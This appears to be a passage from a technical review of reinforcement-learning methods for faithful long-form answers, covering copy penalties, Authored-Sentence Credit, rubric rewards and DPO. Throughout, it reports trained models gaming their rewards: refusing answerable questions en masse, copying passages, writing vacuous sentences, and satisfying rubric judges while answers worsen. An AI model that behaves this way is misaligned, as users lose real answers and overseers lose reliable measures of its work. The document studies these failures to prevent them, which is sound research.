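where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A larger $\beta$ brings these factors closer together, but an answer with a higher reward always gains on one with a lower reward.

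Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what this means for any behaviour a model sometimes shows. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that show it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ the average over the rest. At the optimum, the share becomes

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is higher than $p$ whenever $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$.

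Suppose that 6% of answers are refusals with a reward of 1, and that all other answers earn 0.9. The share of refusals then rises at any penalty weight $\beta$, but by less when the penalty is stronger. It rises to 44% with $\beta$ at 0.04, to 15% at 0.1, and to just under 8% at 0.4.

Refusals seem to earn high rewards. In the run with a copy penalty, 64.5% of answers were refusals, yet on average 92.0% of the sentences in an answer counted as supported. Even if every other answer scored 100%, the refusals must have averaged at least 88%. Refusing was also easy for the model to find, because the prompt told it to say if the passages didn't contain the answer.

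Copying stayed at its starting level under the KL penalty, although one might expect from the formula that it would increase too. Refusals probably offset any extra copying elsewhere, because they contain little copied text and became more common. The Llama models fit this explanation. They refused slightly less often on ASQA under the same penalty, and their copy shares rose from 45.4% to 50.1% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.3% to 57.9% in the 3-billion-parameter one.

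The formula can't predict these percentages because it describes an ideal optimum, whereas GRPO rescales rewards within each group and the models made only one pass through the training questions. Pham and colleagues argue from the formula that no value of $\beta$ would remove the shortcuts, but apart from plain GRPO they report results only for $\beta = 0.04$. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, a KL penalty strong enough to protect quality also prevented most of the learning, which supports this argument.

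*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a more dramatic failure can occur when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning extremely large errors are not very rare. A policy can then raise its average reward without limit by giving a small probability to answers with enormous scores. The KL penalty can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the answers may be no better than before.

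This theorem doesn't explain the refusals, because the reward is the share of supported sentences, which can't exceed 1, and a bounded reward rules out that kind of failure. Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty can lead to good outcomes when errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they warn that it may not when errors and quality are related. They are related here, since the reward is most misleading for answers that copy, refuse or convey very little.

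### Why penalising copying produced refusals

The copy penalty changes the reward to $R-\lambda c(y)$, where $c(y)$ is the answer's copy share. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the difference between the checker's acceptance rates for copied and authored sentences, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B on the training questions. On average, a copied sentence then receives no more reward than an authored one.

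This penalty takes almost no reward away from a refusal. Suppose the other answers in the example above have a copy share of 39%. Their reward falls from 0.9 to about 0.87, and the optimal share of refusals rises from 44% to 61%. The penalty discourages copying but doesn't make a good answer more attractive than a refusal.

The damage was worst on ELI5, where the model refused 95.4% of questions. Across all four models and five test sets, 47.2% of refusals after training with the copy penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part. The Llama models refused less often but wrote much shorter answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's ASQA answers shrank from 24 words to 14.

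Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they penalised length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO and a learned reward model, using four random seeds for each penalty strength. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170 and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model expressed more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty left both accuracy and confidence at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

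A more careful choice of penalty would not fully solve this. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents one unwanted behaviour from increasing at the optimum, which in the notation used here is

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

This depends on averages of $e^{R/\beta}$, which give extra weight to the highest rewards, whereas Pham and colleagues matched ordinary averages. The two approaches agree only when the KL penalty is strong. Even the exact formula controls only one behaviour, so refusals or vacuous sentences could still increase.

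### Why DPO copied more

*Direct Preference Optimization* derives its method (DPO) from the same optimal policy. Pham and colleagues ranked the untrained model's samples by their share of supported sentences. This ranking favours answers with more copying, so the model trained with DPO learned to copy.

They then tried pairs whose copy shares differed by no more than 2 percentage points and whose sentence counts differed by no more than one. This reduced the problem, but copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. The preferred answers may still have been closer to the passages in ways that copy share doesn't measure, such as close paraphrase, and learning to stay close may also have increased verbatim copying.

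*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO can learn an irrelevant feature. Preferred answers may have more of it on average, or it may be correlated with features that do make an answer better. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because they would have the same correlations.

Their approach adds ties, a remedy that Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) had analysed for a simplified type of policy in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the preferred one chosen at random. For copying, a tie could pair a quotation with an equally accurate and useful paraphrase. The matched pairs of Pham and colleagues were not ties, because one answer was better supported than the other.

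### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which scores each sentence separately. A sentence $y_s$ earns

$$r_s=\mathbf{1}[c(y_s)<\tau]\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s,q)<\kappa]\;\phi\big(g(y_s,P)\big),$$

$$\phi(p)=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln\kappa}\right).$$

Here $c(y_s)$ is the sentence's copy share, and $g$ is the checker's probability that a text, either the question $q$ or the passages $P$, supports the sentence. The thresholds $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are both one half.

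The first factor gives a copied sentence zero credit, even if it is accurate. The second gives zero credit to a vacuous sentence, meaning one the checker accepts from the question alone. The third gives an unsupported sentence zero credit and a supported sentence credit that rises with the checker's confidence. A probability of 0.6 gives a credit of 0.26, 0.8 gives 0.68, 0.95 gives 0.93, and 1 gives 1.

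ASC also changes the comparison that determines each advantage. The model writes eight answers to a question, and the method pools all their sentences. If the credits in this pool have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a sentence's advantage is

$$a_s=\frac{r_s-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the sentence gets this advantage. The rest of the training is ordinary GRPO, including a KL penalty of 0.04. The method needs no model beyond the checker, which has to make one extra judgement per authored sentence.

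The following invented group has only two answers. Every sentence in answer A counts as supported, so its ordinary reward is 1. Answer B has one unsupported sentence and a reward of 2/3.

| Answer | Sentence | Checker's probability | Credit | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grounded | 0.95 | 0.93 | +1 | +1.31 |
| A | Grounded | 0.80 | 0.68 | +1 | +0.69 |
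| A | Copied | 0.99 | 0 | +1 | −0.99 |
| A | Vacuous | 0.97 | 0 | +1 | −0.99 |
| B | Grounded | 0.95 | 0.93 | −1 | +1.31 |
| B | Grounded | 0.60 | 0.26 | −1 | −0.34 |
| B | Unsupported | 0.20 | 0 | −1 | −0.99 |

Ordinary GRPO again treats each answer as a whole. ASC makes the copied and vacuous sentences less likely and the better grounded sentence in answer B more likely. It still makes the other sentence in answer B less likely, because that sentence's credit is below the group's average. An accurate sentence in the model's own words can therefore become less likely because the checker's result was uncertain.

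### What the proof covers

Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group. This advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. If none does, all the advantages are zero. They also prove that a sentence's advantage depends only on its own credit and the group's mean and standard deviation, so a good sentence isn't penalized for being next to a bad one.

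The proof follows from the formula because zero is the lowest possible credit and the same increasing function converts every credit in the group into an advantage. The proof concerns the advantages in one update, so it doesn't guarantee that copying will decline over a training run. An update that makes one sentence more likely can also affect similar sentences, because they depend on the same model parameters.

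The guarantee also depends on the tests, which count a close paraphrase as authored if its copy share is below 50%. The graded credit may even encourage such paraphrases, because the checker tends to accept sentences that resemble the passages.

The proof also doesn't limit the number of sentences or require them to be relevant. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with ASC gave the relevant tax rules and then explained how jackpot winners can choose to receive their money. The extra sentence was supported and in the model's own words, but it didn't help answer the question.

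### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested the models on these datasets and on three they had not used in training: CLAPNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset.

They compared ASC with the KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a sentence reward. Like ASC, the sentence reward gives each sentence its own advantage, but it gives full credit to every supported sentence, including copied and vacuous ones.

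Each cell of the table gives two averages over the five datasets. The first is the percentage of authored sentences that a separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, found unsupported. The second is the number of authored sentences per answer that another checker, not used in training, found supported.

| Training | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 2.2 | 7.0 / 2.2 | 17.9 / 1.1 | 24.9 / 0.9 |
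| KL penalty | 3.9 / 2.0 | 3.1 / 1.6 | 12.5 / 1.1 | 16.7 / 0.9 |
| KL and copy penalties | 0.9 / 1.2 | 6.4 / 2.3 | 12.2 / 1.4 | 16.7 / 1.2 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 / 2.2 | 4.5 / 2.4 | 10.7 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 0.9 |
| ASC | 2.9 / 3.0 | 5.4 / 3.0 | 10.9 / 1.6 | 16.1 / 1.6 |

In all 20 combinations, ASC lowered the error rate (by a median of 38%), raised the number of supported authored sentences (by a median of 46%), and reduced copy share, vacuous share and refusals. The sentence reward, by contrast, increased copying in all 20.

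ASC's advantage in error rate alone is small. The other methods reduced the error rate by a median of 31% to 36%, and the sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues exclude most of these results from their ranking because the models took a shortcut, which they define as copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rising by more than 3 percentage points, or answers falling below 85% of their original length.

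With this rule, ASC had the lowest error rate among the remaining methods in 18 of the 20 combinations. If the margin is 10 points instead of 3, that number falls to 8. The sentence reward increased copying by a median of only 3.8 points, so a developer who doesn't mind a little more copying could reasonably choose it.

The increase in authored sentences is more clearly due to ASC, but it overstates how much more readers learn. A model that rewrites a copied sentence in its own words raises the count by one without adding information. On the datasets with reference answers, the share of key points that the models conveyed rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of its original value.

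The answers became more faithful overall. The share of unsupported sentences, counting both copied and authored ones, fell in 18 of the 20 combinations, and the increases in the other two were not statistically significant.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that anyone who corrects one bias in a reward should check for others in the trained model's own outputs. Pham and colleagues did this for copying, length, vacuous sentences and refusals. Their results rule out a large shift to any of these shortcuts, but not to one they didn't measure, such as adding irrelevant facts.

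### Which parts of the method matter

Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with one part of ASC changed at a time. The figures below are averages over the five datasets.

| Version | Error rate | Supported authored sentences | Copy share | Vacuous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
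| One advantage for the whole answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Full credit for any supported sentence that passes the other tests | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

Removing the copy test raised the copy share above the untrained model's 28.1%. The share stayed below 28.1% when the whole answer received a single advantage, so the copy test seems to matter more for preventing copying than the comparison between sentences. That comparison mainly reduced errors and vacuous sentences. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

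Most of these versions had only one training run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

### How judges and people rated the answers

Two judges, Gemma-4-31B and a Mistral model, compared whole answers in both orders. They judged the answers on errors and on how much of the question each one covered, and were instructed not to favour answers for quoting or for being long. The table shows each method's win rate against the untrained model, counting a tie as half a win.

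| Training | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| KL and copy penalties | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Sentence reward | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| ASC | 51.0% | 49.1% |

ASC therefore made answers more faithful without making them noticeably better or worse overall. The sentence reward did almost as well, and in direct comparisons ASC won only 51.5% and 51.1% of the time. These results may slightly understate ASC's quality, because in a separate test the Mistral judge preferred copied text to a paraphrase with the same content in 62.9% of pairs.

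Two graduate-level human annotators checked one authored sentence from each model for each of 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing which model had written it. They found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before the Llama-3.1-8B model was trained with ASC and 24.8% after, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.01$).

The annotators also compared whole answers. They preferred ASC to the untrained model in 22 of 75 pairs, preferred the untrained model in 12, and rated the rest as ties. Chance could explain this result, since a two-sided sign test gives a $p$-value of about 0.12. The preference for ASC over the KL penalty was somewhat clearer, at 28 pairs to 14.

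### Paraphrases, refusals and untested tasks

The models showed little sign of learning to get around the copy test. After training, 9.2% of their authored sentences had a copy share between 40% and 50%, compared with 11.3% before. Close paraphrases became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. These runs were short, so models trained for longer might still find a way around the test.

The loss of appropriate refusals is a more definite drawback. Before training, 85.4% of the models' refusals were to questions that the passages didn't answer. After training with ASC, the models answered most of these questions. Gemma usually rated the original refusal higher, and the ASC response won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. The reward gives a refusal no credit if the checker labels it vacuous or unsupported, even when refusing is right. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified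 refusals.

The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each baseline had only one training run per model. ASC had two runs on Qwen3.5-9B, three on Qwen3.5-4B and one on each Llama model. Every ASC run lowered the error rate on all five datasets, so the improvement over the untrained models seems reliable. The smaller differences between ASC and the sentence reward are less certain.

All these experiments concern long-form question answering. Pham and colleagues did not apply ASC to a model trained on short answers, and ASC might not prevent replies such as "Ballet". That reply has a copy share of zero, so it passes the copy test. It would earn credit if the checker classified it as supported by the passage but not by the question alone.

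Summarisation and simplification also remain untested. A summary request may not contain a question about the subject, which would make the vacuity test less useful. In simplification, a sentence that is already easy to read may be best left unchanged, but the copy test would give it no credit.

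## Training on long-form tasks and varied instructions

Dual-GRPO and Authored-Sentence Credit change how answers are rewarded. A developer can also change the training tasks, so that the model practises writing long answers and the reward grades them directly. Recent studies grade these answers using lists of criteria, rules built from a reference text, or checks that the answer follows explicit instructions.

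### Criteria that change during training

*DR Tulu* describes an 8-billion-parameter model for deep research, which involves searching the web and scientific papers several times and then writing a long report with citations. The project started from the claim that training on short, checkable questions does not carry over to writing such reports. Search-R1 and ASearcher, two 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on short questions, averaged 14.9 and 10.3 on four long-form benchmarks, while an ordinary Qwen3-8B model with ten search results in its prompt averaged 36.5.

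These comparisons don't isolate the effect of short questions, because the models also differ in other ways. Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model whose training also focused on short answers, averaged 50.0. WebThinker-32B averaged 28.9 in its default mode, and on one benchmark its answers were about a twentieth as long as DR Tulu's. The same model averaged 50.2 when the researchers ran it with a fixed workflow for writing reports, so it could evidently write much better reports than its default answers suggested.

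The best controlled evidence for the claim comes from the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, where removing the long-form examples sharply lowered long-form scores and removing the short-form examples hardly changed them. The project doesn't report a comparison between reinforcement learning on short questions and on long ones, starting from the same model.

The main reward comes from a separate rubric for each question. A judge model gives the report a score $J_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion $k$, and the total is

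$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_kJ_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. In an earlier method called Rubrics as Rewards, a strong model writes the criteria in advance from a reference answer, and they stay fixed. DR Tulu adds new criteria as the policy changes:

1. Before training, the software searches the web for each question, and a language model uses the results to write an initial set of criteria. These stay in place throughout.
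2. At each training step, the policy writes eight reports per question. GPT-4.1 reads them, along with the search results they used, and proposes new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The software deletes any new criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. It keeps at most five of the others, choosing those with the most varied scores.

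Deleting criteria with identical scores makes sense because they have no effect on GRPO's advantages.

Reinforcement learning raised the average on the four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's deep research system at the time. The changing criteria explain only a small part of this gain, since in a separate comparison they added at most 2 points over the initial criteria alone. Basing the criteria on search results also helped a little. After 500 steps, fixed criteria written with search results gave an average of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without them. The average before training was 54.7. The final run lasted 4,000 steps and took 70 days.

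### Whether the criteria would catch copied search results

DR Tulu's training also included a reward for citations. For each claim, a judge checks whether the cited text is relevant and supports the claim. A sentence copied from a search result and cited correctly should pass both checks. The researchers recognise this incentive to copy and write that negative criteria can identify and suppress verbatim copying. They don't report how much the model copied before or after training.

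They did reduce a different kind of failure in a small experiment, in which they trained a model repeatedly on a single request for a survey article. At first, the only criterion was that the article should mention a particular early paper. Some outputs contained irrelevant Python code. GPT-4.1 detected this and wrote criteria against it, and the code became less common than in a run where the criterion stayed fixed.

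Copying may be harder to suppress this way. GPT-4.1 is instructed to leave out any criterion that applies equally to all the reports, so it might not write one against copying if all eight reports copied heavily. An existing criterion against copying would also disappear once all eight reports scored the same on it, even if they did so because copying had stopped. The model could then start copying again until GPT-4.1 wrote a new criterion.

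The judge also needs access to the sources. In a version that used Qwen3-8B in place of the GPT models, the model writing the criteria received only the final reports because of limits on input length. It therefore had little way to recognise copied text, yet after 1,000 steps this version gained 4.4 points on the benchmarks, compared with 5.7 for the GPT version. Benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence that the criteria controlled copying.

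DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% on one benchmark. The model may have learned to match its claims to sources more carefully, or to stay closer to the sources' wording. The citation reward was off for about two thirds of the training steps, which would have weakened the incentive to copy. Distinguishing these explanations would require a measure such as copy share.

### Rules built from a reference text

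Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, avoid using a judge during training. In advance, a language model uses good answers to each prompt to prepare two kinds of check: keywords grouped by key point, and short Python programs that test measurable features of style, such as length and formatting. During training, fixed rules compute a score for each kind, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

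For $M$ key points, the content score is

$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,|K_y^m|)}.$$

Here $K_z^m$ is the sequence of keywords for key point $m$ in the order they occur in the reference, and $K_y^m$ is the sequence in the order they occur in the output. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in both in the same order.

Suppose the reference answer to the ballet question has two key points, the type (keywords "ballet" and "performance dance") and the definition (keywords "Italian Renaissance" and "concert dance"). The reply "Ballet" scores 0.5 on the type and 0 on the definition, so its content score is 0.25. Repeating "ballet" six times lowers the score to 0.08, because the output contains more keywords than the reference. An answer with all four keywords in the right order scores 1.

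This reward discourages the bare phrase, but not copying. Any sentence with the right keywords can score 1, even if it is copied from the passage or false, such as one stating that ballet is not a performance dance. The style checks would catch an overly long output, but probably not two well-chosen copied sentences.

Denying extra credit for length was essential. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the formula with the plain share of keywords present, the model wrote extremely long answers and its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The table compares the full method with other ways of training two Qwen base models. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of open-ended requests and instruction following.

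| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with a rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with reference-based rules | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The rules beat the rubric judge by 2.8 and 2.6 points and added less than 1% to the time per training step, compared with 6% for the judge. But the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak choice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while another available judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of both. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reference-based rules would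 beat a good rubric judge.

### Transfer from long answers to short ones

Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for deep research. They divided each attempt into planning, research, review and answering, and a judge scored each stage with its own criteria. The tokens in a stage share an advantage that depends on that stage's score and on how well later stages went. Reinforcement learning on only long-form questions raised the average score on four long-form benchmarks from 49.2 to 55.5.

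It also raised short-answer accuracy, as it had for DR Tulu:

| Short-answer test | *DR Tulu*, before | After | Li and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| 2Wiki | 66.5 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| WebWalker | 31.9 | 39.0 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | not tested | not tested | 37.0 | 53.0 |
| Average | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 |

In both projects, most of the improvement was on tests that require a lot of searching. DeepSearchQA alone accounts for 70% of the gain that Li and colleagues report. The models probably became better at finding information, which helps with questions of any length. Their supervised fine-tuning had already included short answers, so these results don't show that a model can learn to give short answers from long-form training alone.

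Transfer may be easier in this direction because writing a good report involves finding many individual facts, whereas answering a short question gives no practice in organising or explaining them. The grading may also make transfer look easier. DR Tulu's short-answer tests used a judge to decide whether the answer was correct, so a model that wrote a full paragraph could still pass, but a model that answers "Comedy clubs." can't pass a summarisation test.

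Jiang and colleagues made a more even comparison, though with mathematics rather than passages. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 examples of one kind, 10,000 of the other, or 5,000 of each.

| Training | Mathematics average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended requests | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

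Training on open-ended requests produced 64% of the gain in mathematics that mathematics training did, and mathematics training produced 60% of the gain on open-ended requests that open-ended training did. Transfer was about equally strong in both directions, though a base model has a lot to learn from any training, such as when to stop writing. Training on a mixture of the two kept nearly all of both gains, which suggests that a developer who needs both kinds of answer should train on both.

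### Rewards for following instructions

Another option is to vary the instructions and reward the model for following them. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) did this with GRPO in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They took a wide range of requests and added constraints that a program can check.

Pyatkin and colleagues also built IFBench, a benchmark of 58 constraint types that were new to the models. Many models scored above 80% on the older IFEval benchmark, which has only 25 types. On IFBench, leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. Some of the gap must have another cause, because they deliberately made the new constraints challenging.

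Another of their experiments gives better evidence of overfitting. They trained on the same constraint types as the test but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Scores were consistently lower than when the training numbers included the test numbers. Training on a wide range of numbers worked at least as well as training on exactly the test range. Training on several constraints per prompt also helped, even when the training prompts had more constraints than the test prompts.

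The overfitting was only partial, since performance also improved on constraint types that weren't in the training data. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which tests those unseen types, and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, which tests types the model was trained on. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that trained models tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice may follow the rule but write a worse recipe. The researchers suggest adding a preference reward to balance the constraint and the task.

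*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a reasoning model as a judge. Programs check length, format and keywords, and the judge checks everything else, such as style and content. The reward is the average of the two results. The training set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need the judge.

This training raised the supervised Tülu 3 model's score on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5%. It also raised accuracy on the third turn of conversations in several languages from 40.3% to 54.0%, although the training prompts were all single requests in English. On CFBench, a broader test of constraints, the full method raised the score from 63% to 72%. Without the judge, when only the programs provided a reward, the score fell to 59%.

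The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while Pyatkin and colleagues found a drop. These results may not conflict, because the two groups started from different versions of Tülu 3. The version Pyatkin and colleagues used had already learned from human preferences and started with a higher score, and both models ended up at about the same score. A fair test of whether the judge protects general quality would require training the same version separately with each reward.

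For summaries, a reward of this kind could rule out fragments by requiring a certain number of sentences, but the model could still copy those sentences from the source text. Some of Pyatkin and colleagues' training constraints tell the model to copy part of the prompt. Copying is reasonable when a user requests it, as long as the model doesn't learn to do it in other cases.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

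The main objection to training on long-form tasks is that a model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of writing better. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with GRPO and fixed rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

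At regular intervals, the researchers counted how often all three panel models rejected the credit that the policy had just started to receive on a criterion. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of rejected credits, weighted by importance, rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% without growing.

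The errors were mostly ordinary oversights in which the judges gave credit to answers that covered only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or were merely on the right topic. Both judges made nearly the same mix of these errors, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other judge.

A more accurate judge did not solve the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

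A liking for shorter answers may explain part of the panel's preference, but the trained model also made more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest one-sided rubrics as an explanation. Of the rubrics' weight, 90.2% rewards an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% rewards it for being correct or for leaving something out. After training, the model satisfied more criteria of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). This is a correlation, and a training run with more weight on the second kind would test the explanation.

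The evidence also comes from only one training run per setting, and models rather than people judged the whole answers. Even so, the result is a serious problem for DR Tulu and the model that Li and colleagues trained, because rubrics supplied most of their benchmark scores as well as their rewards. Both projects report gains on HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which Mahmoud and colleagues found the same conflict between rubric scores and overall preference. DR Tulu's changing criteria can include penalties, which might reduce the problem. Comparing whole reports without a rubric would show whether they do.

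In *DR Tulu*, a run that skipped supervised fine-tuning earned the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks than the run that included it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. It tracked the panel's rubric scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped shrinking midway through the runs with GPT-4o-mini while the training reward kept rising. However, it can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because it measures how closely the policy follows that rubric.

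### Which methods have been tested against copying

All of these studies test general quality, accuracy or instruction following. None includes a copy share in its main results, or separate scores for summarising or simplifying a supplied passage. The second column of the table is an inference from how each reward works.

| Training | What a relevant copied sentence could earn | Closest reported test |
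|---|---|---|
| *DR Tulu* | Credit for content and citation, unless a criterion penalises copying | Citation accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Credit for content, unless a criterion penalises copying | Rubric scores for reports |
| Jiang and colleagues | Full content credit if the keywords match | Similarity to reference answers |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Full credit if it meets the constraints | Copying when the prompt requests it |
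| Peng and colleagues | Full credit if it passes the programs and the judge | Following constraints on style and content |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Credit for each required point it contains | Overall preference without a rubric |

Long-form training increased copying in the Qwen model that Pham and colleagues trained with plain GRPO, so it may not prevent copying on its own.
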